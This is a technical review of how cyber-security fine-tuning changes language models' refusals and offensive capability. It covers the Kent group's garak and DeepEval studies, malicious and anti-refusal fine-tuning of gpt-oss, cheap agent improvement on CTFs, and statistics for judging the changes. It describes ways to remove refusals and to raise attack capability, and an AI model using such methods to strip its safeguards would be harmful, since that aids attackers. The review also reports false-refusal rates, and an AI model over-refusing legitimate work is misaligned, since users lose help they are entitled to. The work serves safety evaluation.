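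The assumption of equally wide curves may also fail. Malicious requests could vary more than legitimate ones, from obvious attacks to carefully disguised ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative index for this case:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [s × z(refusal rate) − z(false refusal rate)]

Here s is the width of the legitimate curve divided by the width of the malicious one. If s were 0.8, the starting model would score 2.1 and model A 2.3, so model A would seem to discriminate slightly better. To estimate s, the evaluator has to measure both refusal rates at several levels of caution, for example under several system prompts.

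### Agents that refuse late or not at all

An agent works through many steps, so its first reply may not predict what it does. It may accept a task but stop when it discovers that the target is a hospital, or decline at first but continue after the scaffold prompts it again. Suppose an agent is given 100 malicious tasks and declines 20 in its first reply. It later carries out five of those anyway, and it abandons 30 of the other 80 before doing any harm. Its refusal rate based on first replies is 20%, but it withheld harmful help on 45% of the tasks.

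Even a single study can count refusals differently from one test to another. Kassianik and colleagues treated an agent's message as a refusal if it contained an apology or policy phrase and no command, or if the provider's filter blocked it. On Cybench, they counted only failed attempts that ended in such a message or triggered the filter. On the defensive exercise, they counted any refusal, even if the agent later answered correctly and earned points. The two refusal rates are therefore not comparable. The software also normally ended an attempt at the first refusal it detected, which saved money but kept the evaluator from seeing whether the agent would have continued.

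Letting the agent continue in an isolated environment is more informative than scoring only its first reply, because evaluators can record whether it declined at the start, at which step it stopped, and whether it took any harmful action. This matters for models trained on trajectories, because if every training example continues until the flag appears, the fine-tuned model may learn never to stop partway, even if its first replies to written requests change little.

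The evaluator should also check how much refusals depend on the wording of a request and how much on the actual target. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' refusals followed the wording more than the system they were actually targeting. An agent's refusal rate may therefore reflect its reaction to a description of the target rather than to the target itself. Varying the wording and the target separately, before and after fine-tuning, would show which reaction the training changed.

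## Studies that compare safety before and after cyber fine-tuning

Two studies from the University of Kent are the best-known evidence that fine-tuning on cyber security data makes models less safe. Both used CyberLLMInstruct and reported large losses in safety in every model. The researchers scored the models against a list of software risks, only some of which concern a model's willingness to help an attacker. Neither study counted refusals on a matched set of malicious and legitimate requests.

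### Seven models tested with DeepEval

In the first study, ElZemity and colleagues fine-tuned seven open-weight models for ten epochs, or ten passes through the dataset. They used DeepEval, an open-source testing tool, to attack each model before and after fine-tuning. They chose GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate the attacks partly because its safeguards were weak, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The tool tested 25 vulnerabilities with 11 attack techniques each, such as encoding a request or spreading it over several turns, for a total of 275 attacks.

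The vulnerabilities came from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main risks in software built on language models. On a scale from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure), scores fell for every model in all ten categories. The table shows the scores for prompt injection, which means manipulating a model through its input.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
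| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the best score before fine-tuning and the worst afterwards. Its score fell more than that of a model nearly nine times its size, although ElZemity and colleagues suggest that larger models may lose more.

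The number of attacks behind each score is unclear. Prompt injection seems to count as one vulnerability, which would give it 11 attacks. But no share of 11 attacks equals 0.95 or 0.15, so the scores must come from some other calculation, which the paper doesn't explain. Supply-chain risk also has a score, although the researchers tested it only indirectly, through the other categories.

The exact starting models are also uncertain. For six of the seven, the reference list links to a version without "instruct" in its name, which is usually a base model. Base models have little refusal training, so a starting score of 0.95 would be surprising. The links may be imprecise, but anyone repeating the study would need to know which versions it used.

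### Four models tested with garak

In the follow-up, ElZemity and colleagues fine-tuned four models for three epochs and tested them with garak, a tool that runs fixed sets of attacks called probes. They grouped the probes into seven of the ten OWASP categories and averaged the results of five runs. Here the score is a failure rate, so higher is worse.

Mistral 7B's failure rate on prompt injection rose from 9.1% to 68.7% after fine-tuning. When the group fine-tuned the same starting model on a reworded version of the dataset, with added warnings and defensive context, its failure rate was 6.3%. The table gives the average failure rates of the four models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek R1 8B), calculated from the published scores.

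| Category | What the probes try to make the model do | Starting model | Original pairs | Reworded pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Adopt an unrestricted persona; obey hidden or encoded instructions | 8.8% | 68.8% | 5.1% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Complete passages from books and news articles; leak data through an image link | 17.3% | 59.9% | 12.2% |
| Data and model poisoning | Write malware; produce toxic text | 13.0% | 72.6% | 11.8% |
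| Improper output handling | Help with malicious uses; use slurs and profanity | 9.3% | 51.0% | 5.2% |
| Excessive agency | Output strings that could attack other software | 14.4% | 64.2% | 10.1% |
| Embedding weaknesses | Repeat text endlessly; give wrong answers about prime numbers and connected graphs | 21.6% | 65.4% | 7.0% |
| Misinformation | Accept false claims; recommend software packages that don't exist | 16.4% | 75.5% | 20.5% |

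The number of tests varies widely, with 5,425 for prompt injection and only 60 for excessive agency. Eight of the 12 published scores for excessive agency can't be averages of five runs of 60 tests. For example, Mistral's starting rate is 14.2%, but the nearest possible values are 14.0% and 14.3%. The researchers may have weighted the probes in a way the paper doesn't describe. Still, the mismatch is a reason to want the individual results, especially since the first study's knowledge scores match those of other models in an earlier publication.

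The follow-up, which ElZemity and colleagues call an independent validation, uses a different tool from the first study. However, the same three researchers ran both studies with the same dataset and learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), and three of the four models appear in both. An error in the training data or training code could therefore affect both sets of results.

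The two studies' prompt injection results are close. Subtracting the first study's scores from 1 gives rough failure rates of 65% for Llama 3 8B and 75% for Mistral 7B, compared with 63.2% and 68.7% in the follow-up. The follow-up used less than a third as many epochs, so most of the decline in safety may happen early in training.

### Which categories come close to willingness

The OWASP list is for people who build applications, and most of its risks are ways an application can fail its owner or users. In a typical prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email to turn a user's assistant against that user. Willingness is whether a model will help a user who openly asks for help attacking someone else. A model can resist prompt injection but comply with such requests, or the reverse.

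Training can also make a model's responses safer without much improving its resistance to prompt injection. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an open model whose share of safe responses rose by an average of 26 percentage points after safety fine-tuning, while its score on prompt injection rose only from 54.6% to 56.6%.

In the garak study, the probes that come closest to measuring willingness are the malware requests, which ElZemity and colleagues placed under "data and model poisoning", and a set called "malicious uses", which they placed under "improper output handling". The category names are misleading, since data poisoning normally means tampering with a model's training data, which these probes don't do. In the DeepEval study, the closest match is "illegal activity", one of five vulnerabilities in the poisoning category, along with bias, toxicity, graphic content and personal safety.

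Even these two categories each mix requests for help with tests of offensive language, so neither measures only willingness to help. *garak* (2024) describes one probe in the poisoning category that uses a small language model to steer a conversation until the target produces toxic text. The published average of 72.6% could reflect a large rise in toxic language and a smaller rise in compliance with malware requests, or the reverse. Reporting the malware probes separately would show which, without requiring new tests.

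The persona probes in the prompt injection category are also relevant because they try to get around refusals, but they measure how well refusals hold up under pressure. A model that complies with a plainly worded malicious request has lost more of its safety than one that complies only when tricked.

The results for "embedding weaknesses" are the strangest. The probes in this category include questions about prime numbers and connected graphs, but they don't test embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The average failure rate roughly tripled after fine-tuning. General damage to the model could explain why it would get more of these questions wrong, but greater willingness to help attackers doesn't. Such damage could also raise failure rates in the other categories.

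After fine-tuning on the original pairs, Llama 3 had the lowest failure rate in all seven categories, followed by Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek. This ranking is consistent with a single broad cause, since separate weaknesses in copyright, slurs, mathematics and malware would be unlikely to produce the same order every time.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to safety

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo and also measure how much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. For the harmless data, they used Alpaca and Dolly, two general-purpose sets of instructions and answers. They tested two models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, using the same system prompt before and after training. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of replies that received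 the worst rating.

| Model | Dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

This took a single epoch. Benign training consistently did more damage in some categories, including malware, so a rise in compliance with malware requests doesn't prove that the training data contained anything about malware.

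Training settings also affect how much safety a model loses. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) generally did more damage, while extra epochs didn't necessarily add to it. *DataRx* (2026) also identifies the learning rate as important and suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk by using low rates.

The Kent group's learning rate was 0.0002, ten times the standard rate that Qi and colleagues used for Llama 2. The difference matters less if the group trained adapters, which tolerate higher rates. Neither list of settings mentions adapters, but the group may have used them, because full training of Llama 2 70B wouldn't fit on the group's single graphics processor. The training runs were also long. With the stated batch sizes, the follow-up took about 10,300 steps per model and the first study nearly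 69,000, whereas dozens of steps of hostile training can be enough to undo safety training.

### The missing controls

A before-and-after comparison shows the combined effect of everything in the training. To find out how much of that effect comes from the cyber content, researchers would have to repeat the training with one thing changed at a time.

Most importantly, researchers could train the same starting models on an equally large set of unrelated, harmless pairs, with the same learning rate and number of steps. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), which has a similar design, reports that attacks succeeded more often against Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B after training on mathematics, sentiment analysis or code, and more often still when the data included harmful samples. Training on CyberLLMInstruct raised Mistral's failure rate on prompt injection by 60 percentage points. If an unrelated dataset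 raised it from 9% to 60%, the cyber content would explain only about nine of those points.

CyberLLMInstruct mixes malicious and benign records, and ElZemity and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate the effects of the two. Fine-tuning on a dataset of only defensive security records would separate the effect of the subject from the effect of malicious intent. The first of the two papers mentions examples of harmful code segments in the malicious records, but the second states that the data has no actual harmful code.

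Suppose, for illustration, that training on mathematics raised compliance with malware requests by 25 points, defensive security data raised it by 35, and CyberLLMInstruct raised it by 60. If these effects add up, about 25 points would come from the training itself, 10 from the subject of security and 25 from the offensive material. A company could avoid the increase from offensive material by filtering its data, but it would need different training settings or added safety data to reduce the increase from the training itself.

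A shorter run would show when the model stops refusing harmful requests. The researchers could save copies of the model after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps and test each for knowledge and refusals. Stopping early might help if the model learns the material before the refusals disappear, but it won't help if they disappear in the first 100 steps and the model learns the material much later.

The last missing control is a check for whether fine-tuning made the model worse at following instructions in general. A model with this problem may answer a malware request with repeated words or half a recipe, and a keyword-based test would count that reply as help. Evaluators can detect the problem by giving the original and fine-tuned models ordinary tasks with strict instructions, and by having people read a sample of the replies counted as safety failures.

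### Evidence from other security models

The tests of Trend Micro's Primus model include parts of these controls. Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on security text, then on a small instruction dataset whose security tasks were all defensive. They used a learning rate of 0.000001, 200 times lower than the Kent group's. They then merged the trained model with the original, combining their weights in a three-to-one ratio.

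They also checked instruction-following with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates conversations from 1 to 10. The score fell from 8.35 to 7.91 after instruction training, and merging raised it to 8.29. This check would have been useful in the Kent studies, where the training was much more aggressive.

Yu and colleagues compared the starting and merged models with garak and reported "no significant differences", but some of the changes are large. The score rose from 14.3% to 29.0% on malware requests, from 29.0% to 41.7% on jailbreaks, and from 59.7% to 84.2% on a hallucination test.

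Yu and colleagues don't state whether higher garak scores are better. They probably are, because both models score 100% on encoded attacks and are unlikely to have failed every time. In that case, the security model resisted malware requests better than its starting model. If the scores are failure rates instead, it complied with malware requests twice as often. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse safe requests that sound dangerous, the score fell from 93.2% to 83.2%. If that score is the share of safe requests answered, false refusals rose from about 7% to 17%, which fits a model that became more cautious in general.

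Training on security text probably doesn't have to cause safety losses like those in the Kent studies. The data, the learning rate and the merging all changed together, so it isn't clear which difference protected the model. Yu and colleagues ran garak only on the merged model, so merging may have restored refusals that training had weakened. Testing the model just before the merge would show whether it did.

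*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* states that Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct rejected or safely answered 92% of 400 malicious prompts from HarmBench, a general safety benchmark, and did significantly better than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The developers had given it no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction tuning.

However, this result compares two ways of turning a pre-trained model into an assistant, not one model before and after fine-tuning. Cisco started from a version of Llama that had only had pre-training, rather than from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether security data weakens existing refusals. HarmBench also covers many subjects besides hacking, and Cisco ran the test itself. For the model's successor, Cisco added safety data to a training set of about two million examples, over a quarter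 of them about security, according to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*.

Other existing models could easily be compared with the Kent results. *RedSage* (2026) lists Lily-Cybersecurity, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on 22,000 hand-written and lightly edited conversations. Running the same garak probes on Lily and its exact starting model would show whether a smaller, hand-written security dataset also raises the failure rate to nearly 70%.

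### Did the reworded data preserve refusals?

After training on the Kent group's reworded dataset, the four models had lower failure rates than their starting models in six of the seven categories. Their failure rates were slightly higher in the seventh, misinformation.

The reworded run also serves as a partial control. It used the same starting models, training settings and number of pairs, yet safety scores hardly fell. If the published scores are right, a high learning rate and a long run can't be enough on their own to cause the losses, so the wording of the data must matter too. The run doesn't fully replace a control trained on unrelated data, because the added warnings could have counteracted damage from the training.

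The scores don't show what the models learned to do. Safety data usually teaches refusal directly. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), for example, pairs harmful requests with refusals. The Kent group's reworded answers keep the technical content, so they most directly teach a model to answer the request and add a warning. A model that did this could be almost as useful to an attacker as one trained on the original pairs, since an attacker can ignore the warnings. Whether garak would flag this behavior depends on how much each probe's detector relies on cautious phrases.

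The running times, however, suggest that the models trained on the reworded pairs gave short replies, many of which may have been refusals. Mistral 7B took 69 minutes to complete the garak tests before fine-tuning, 112 minutes after training on the original pairs and 65 minutes after training on the reworded ones. The other three models show the same pattern. ElZemity and colleagues attribute the longest times to more detailed answers and note that the starting models often refused quickly. If the models trained on the reworded pairs had given the same detailed answers with warnings added, they should have taken at least as long as those trained on the original pairs, but they were faster than the starting models.

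This evidence is weak for cyber requests. Malware requests are only part of a category that makes up 15% of the tests, so the models could have given long, helpful answers to them without much effect on the total time. The reworded models also had a failure rate of 7.0% on the errors grouped under embedding weaknesses, compared with 21.6% for the starting models. Since warnings about misuse don't teach mathematics, one possible explanation is that the models often declined to answer and the detectors counted this as success.

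ElZemity and colleagues conclude that the method preserves technical usefulness, but they don't report testing the usefulness of the models fine-tuned on reworded data. They also don't report a false refusal rate, so the models may have learned to avoid most questions.

The obvious alternative, mixing ordinary refusals into the training data, has partly worked. When Qi and colleagues added 250 refusals to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after training was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. Adding 1,000 gave 22.1%, still well above the 5.5% before any fine-tuning. The reworded data seems to do better, which makes it more important to find out how it works.

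To do so, an evaluator could give matched malicious and legitimate cyber requests to three models: the starting model, one trained on the original pairs and one trained on the reworded pairs. After counting the refusals, the evaluator would delete every sentence in the replies that contains a warning, mentions the law or explains a defensive use. Security experts who don't know which model produced each reply would then rate how much the remaining text would help an attacker. The table shows how to interpret the results for the model trained on the reworded pairs.

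| Refusals of malicious requests | Help left after deleting warnings | Refusals of legitimate requests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the starting model | Little | About the same as the starting model | Rewording preserved refusals |
| About the same as the model trained on original pairs | About the same as that model | Few | The model adds warnings to the same content |
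| Few | Little | Few | The model answers but leaves out harmful details |
| More than the starting model | Little | Many more than the starting model | The model avoids security questions in general |

The evaluator should also train a fourth model on pairs that DeepSeek-R1 has reworded without adding safety text. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the whole dataset, so the rewritten pairs may differ from the originals in length and style as well as in their warnings. If the fourth model also kept its refusals, the warnings would not be the cause of the kept refusals.

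## Training a model for the worst case before testing it

The Kent group fine-tuned models to find out how security data affects them. A developer can also fine-tune a model to test its risks before releasing its weights. Attackers can keep training the model once they have the weights, so the developer can first train a private copy for attacks and test it. Wallace and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning.

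Evaluators train a model for the worst case to estimate what a determined adversary could achieve with a stated budget, level of skill and supply of data. The term "worst case" is slightly misleading because the score reflects only what one team achieved under its own assumptions, so evaluators need to publish those assumptions with the score. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes a way to classify the adversaries they might assume.

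### Three reasons a score can rise

Malicious fine-tuning can raise a model's score by getting it to attempt tasks it used to refuse, by making it reliable at tasks it could previously do only occasionally, or by teaching it to do tasks it couldn't do before.

The reason for a gain affects what a developer can do about it. Restoring compliance takes little money or skill. Attackers can often bring out capability a model already has without any training by making more attempts or using a better scaffold. New capability depends most on the attacker's data, so keeping detailed records of attacks private should do the most to prevent it.

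Restored compliance is the easiest effect of fine-tuning to isolate. The evaluator makes one version of the model that no longer refuses and another that has also trained on cyber tasks. If the first version scores higher than the starting model, the gain is mostly restored compliance. Any further gain in the second version is capability that the cyber training brought out or added.

It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning taught the model a capability or brought out one it already had. The evaluator can check by giving the starting model many attempts at each task, with a good scaffold and plenty of time. If the starting model succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts and the fine-tuned model succeeds in 60, training brought out an existing ability. If the starting model never succeeds, the fine-tuned model may have learned something new. But 100 failures don't rule out a rare ability, because a model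 that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

Recent material allows a cleaner test of whether fine-tuning taught the model something new or brought out what it could already do. If the adaptation data describes a technique that was unpublished when the starting model's training data ended, and the model can use the technique only after fine-tuning, it probably learned it from that data. The source of the training examples also helps answer this question. Training a model on its own successful attempts mostly brings out existing capability, because every example is something the model has already done, while training on a stronger model's attempts could also teach it something new.

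### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed a strong adversary with expertise in machine learning, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect hacking data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This adversary could train gpt-oss much further but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers made one version with anti-refusal training, further training that stops a model from refusing unsafe requests. They made another with reinforcement learning on 264 CTF challenges, giving the model a terminal with security tools and a web browser. They then tested the models on the held-out professional challenges and on five small cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. In the medium one, the model has to break into an online shop and move between several machines.

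They compared the results with those of o3, an OpenAI model with private weights. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be well below the "High" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, the level at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. If gpt-oss couldn't match o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, it was probably below that level too.

After training, gpt-oss scored slightly higher on the professional challenges, but the new score was within the confidence intervals of the old one. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the cyber tests. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints.

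The small rise on the professional challenges is weak evidence that training helped. The paper calls its intervals 95% intervals, but they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers 90%. They also reflect only the variation between attempts at the same challenges, not the chance involved in which challenges were in the test. Intervals that covered 95% and included both sources of variation would be wider.

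The test could also have missed a real improvement because the intervals are for pass@12. If training doubled a model's chance of solving a challenge from 20% to 40% per attempt, its pass@12 would rise only from 93% to almost 100%. Training could therefore have made gpt-oss much more reliable on challenges it could already sometimes solve, with little effect on the score.

### Other ways to improve gpt-oss

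The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a precursor of o3. In one variant, gpt-oss first reworded those attempts to bring them closer to what it would normally write. In a separate experiment, the model proposed several possible commands at each step and chose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

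An attacker can also simply keep trying. To estimate how far this would go, the researchers fitted a curve to the model's results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α reflects how much repeated attempts add. An α of 1 means the attempts are independent, while a lower value means the model tends to fail in the same way each time. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. For comparison, seven independent attempts would be enough if each had a 20% chance of success.

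This estimate is rough because the curve always approaches 100%, but some challenges may be broken or too hard for the model to ever solve. In that case, reaching 75% could take far more attempts or be impossible. Wallace and colleagues think hundreds of attempts could be feasible for a well-funded group searching open-source code on its own machines, but would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

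### Why training helped so little

Most of the observed failures had little to do with security. The model misunderstood time limits, wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills, so a short period of training on CTFs was unlikely to improve them much. Web access didn't help much either. Even after training, 74% of the time the model made no attempt to browse, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

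The training set may also have been too small. It had many cryptography challenges but no real zero-day vulnerabilities. Cyber-Zero's 14B model improved more when its data covered more of the 4,610 challenges. An adversary with more data than OpenAI used might therefore have improved gpt-oss further, although gpt-oss had less room for easy improvement than the Cyber-Zero models.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models in biology, but only with o3 in cyber security. The cyber results are therefore good evidence that gpt-oss was less capable than o3, but not good evidence of how much it added to what attackers could already download. The researchers also warn against judging releases only by how much each one adds, because a series of models could reach a dangerous level in small steps, none of which looked serious.

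### Why removing refusals made no visible difference

gpt-oss never refused any of the cyber tests, so anti-refusal training could not make it attempt more of them. The scores therefore carried no information about its willingness to help with attacks. A reader could easily take the flat result to mean that the model's refusals were hard to remove, or that removing them was harmless. Neither conclusion follows.

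Results can be very different when a model does refuse, as in the biology tests. On written questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it always refused. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement across their biology tests to anti-refusal training and web browsing. If they had not also tested a version with only anti-refusal training, much of the gain from restored compliance might have looked like new knowledge of biology.

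This contrast probably reflects the wording of the tests as much as the difference between cybersecurity and biology. CTF challenges are plainly exercises, while questions about creating a biological threat describe real harm. Anti-refusal training removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe prompts in general, so a set of written cyber requests might well have shown a large change.

### Improving an agent for less than $36

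Wei and colleagues assumed a much poorer adversary, with only eight GPU hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, at a total cost of less than $36. They also excluded outside help, such as a stronger model or written solutions, because it would make it harder to tell how much of the risk came from the model itself, a question that could matter for legal liability.

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, and removed the scaffold's option to give up. They divided the 90 solvable tasks in InterCode-CTF into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks, with a similar mix of difficulty in each. They then tried five ways to improve the agent.

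| Change | When the adversary uses the computing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | During the attack | Higher success, but less gain from each additional attempt |
| More rounds of commands per attempt | During the attack | Higher success, though the agent often got stuck repeating a command |
| A new prompt after each failure | During the attack | The largest gain within the budget |
| Fine-tuning on its own successes | Before the attack | Higher success on test tasks after five epochs |
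| A redesigned workflow | Before the attack | Higher pass@1, but uneven results during the search |

The relative gain of more than 40% over the original agent's pass@1 of 0.58 means a success rate of at least 0.81 on the test tasks, or about eight more of the 36 tasks solved. However, the original agent had only one attempt at each task. The largest gain came from rewriting the prompt between attempts, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Part of the gain therefore comes from having more attempts.

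Rewriting the prompt worked better than repeating the attempt unchanged, so the rewriting itself helped somewhat. The researchers chose each method's best setting by its score on the test tasks, which probably makes the gains look slightly larger than they are.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on the agent's 33 successes from a single run through the development tasks. Five epochs helped, but ten made the model's attempts less varied, which lowered its pass@k at larger k. An attacker who can try repeatedly would therefore do better to stop training early.

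Since no solutions or stronger models were involved, these gains are best seen as drawing out capability the model already had. They are still a serious concern, because an inexperienced attacker doesn't need to know how to solve a challenge, only how to let the agent practise and how to check whether it has succeeded.

### Reconciling the two results

OpenAI assumed a budget at least 27,000 times as large as the one in Wei and colleagues' study but reported a much smaller improvement. Comparing the details side by side makes the results easier to reconcile.

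| | OpenAI | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | gpt-oss-120b, after extensive reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct |
| Assumed computing budget | Seven figures | Under $36 |
| Cyber training examples | 264 challenges | 33 successful attempts |
| Test tasks | Professional CTFs and five cyber ranges | 36 high-school CTFs |
| Main comparison | Trained model with the original model and o3 | Best result of any change with one attempt by the original agent |
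| Result | Slight rise on CTFs; 0% on ranges without hints | Relative gain of over 40% |

The choice of baseline probably explains much of the difference. The 40% gain includes the benefit of more attempts, while OpenAI compared models given the same number of attempts. OpenAI also found that more attempts raised the score, but it didn't count this as an effect of training.

Earlier training is another likely cause. gpt-oss went through extensive reinforcement learning before release, so it probably had less hidden capability to bring out. Wei and colleagues' model was older and had more to gain from practice with an agent scaffold. The CTF-Dojo results fit this explanation, since a Qwen3 model of the same size gained about 10 points from only 486 trajectories.

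Task difficulty also mattered. The Qwen model already solved 58% of its high-school tasks, so many of the remaining ones may have been only slightly too hard for it. The cyber ranges in the OpenAI study were so hard that even a substantial improvement might have left the score at zero. Wei and colleagues' training and test tasks also came from the same high-school competition, which makes it easier for training to carry over to the test.

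These explanations are plausible, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show how much each explanation matters. An evaluator could find out by applying the same training to both starting models and testing them on both sets of tasks. If gpt-oss gained little even on tasks of moderate difficulty, its earlier training would be the best explanation. If it gained as much as the Qwen model, task difficulty would probably matter more.

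### What the adversary's budget has to cover

An adversary pays for fine-tuning once, but pays for attempts at every target. Suppose an attempt costs $5 and succeeds 10% of the time, so each success costs $50 on average. If fine-tuning doubles the success rate, each success costs $25, and the adversary recovers $10,000 spent on fine-tuning after 400 successes. An attacker who needs only a few successes would spend less by making more attempts without fine-tuning, unless the target allows only one attempt.

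AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one attempt at a cyber range, using 100 million tokens, costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 but $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lower price, 367 attempts would cost about $440, so a worst-case test that stops after ten attempts could underestimate even a poorly funded attacker. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and publishing evidence that it has stopped.

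The number of training steps is a poor measure of how much time or money training takes. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting good training data may be harder, but they consider it unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

Hardware can also be an obstacle for the largest models. According to Forkast, the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the full weights would take at least 18 of them, and ordinary training needs considerably more. Compressing the model would reduce the memory needed, and an attacker can rent the hardware, but the $36 in Wei and colleagues' study would not realistically cover fine-tuning a model this large.

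An evaluator should therefore state separately the money, hardware, data, expertise and number of attempts used in training. Scores at several budgets would also be more informative than a single worst-case score. If $500 of training produces nearly all of the gain available for $1 million, many more people can afford the training and so pose a risk.

### Tests since 2025

Both studies date from 2025, and open-weight models have improved greatly since then. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. It also calls on developers to consider other modifications, such as merging or compressing models.

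Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* cites an April 2026 study by Yong and colleagues in which about $500 of fine-tuning cut Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on HarmBench from 100% to 5%. This figure is second-hand and covers harmful requests in general, but it fits the earlier evidence that refusals cost little to remove. Srsly Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reports that an independent evaluation found K2.5 competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cyber tasks. With its refusals removed, the model could therefore be useful to an attacker even if fine-tuning taught it nothing new.

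Other models refuse so few unsafe requests that training them to comply would make little difference. The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested succeeded on 59–64% of unsafe requests, almost as often as on safe ones (62–68%). A worst-case test of such a model should focus on capability.

Prominent capability tests in 2026 have used models that were not specially trained for attacks. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' capabilities, and says its results probably underestimate their maximum slightly. The gpt-oss study gives some support for a small underestimate, since that model had also been trained extensively and gained little from further training. Measuring the underestimate would require fine-tuning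 these models and testing them again.

Training a model before testing it could help explain why it fails. In AISI's tests on the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the necessary security skill or the ability to manage a long task. An evaluator could train one copy of the model on the security skill and another on long tasks without security content, then see which got further.

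The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but well behind the leading US models, and that its safeguards didn't block the tests. Forkast reports that on The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the US models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. These results leave room to detect both small and large gains from fine-tuning, which wasn't possible with the ranges in the gpt-oss study.

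Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, would allow a better test of whether fine-tuning teaches new skills. An evaluator could fine-tune the released version on security data at several budgets and measure how much this narrows its 9.5-point gap with the version trained on the cyber material. The evaluator could also give the released version more attempts and a better scaffold, without fine-tuning, to see how much of that improvement it could achieve with skills it already had.

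## Deciding whether a measured change is real and matters

Most reported fine-tuning gains range from a few points to a dozen, on tests with 36 to a few hundred tasks. Chance alone can produce changes of that size. A real change may also be too small to matter, or may leave the model well behind other models that anyone can download.

### Comparing the models task by task

Since both models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare their results one task at a time. Only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails give evidence about which model is better.

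In the following invented example, the starting model solves 14 of 40 tasks and the fine-tuned model solves 18.

| | Fine-tuned model solves it | Fine-tuned model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model solves it | 12 | 2 |
| Starting model fails | 6 | 20 |

The score rose by 10 points, but only eight tasks changed, with six gained and two lost. If training made no difference, each changed task would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. Eight tosses split at least as unevenly as six to two in 74 of 256 possible outcomes, or 29%. That probability, 0.29, is the p-value of the exact McNemar test. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a change statistically significant.

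The approximate 95% margin of error for the change depends on the number of gains (G), losses (L) and tasks (n):

Margin = 1.96 × √(G + L − (G − L)² / n) / n

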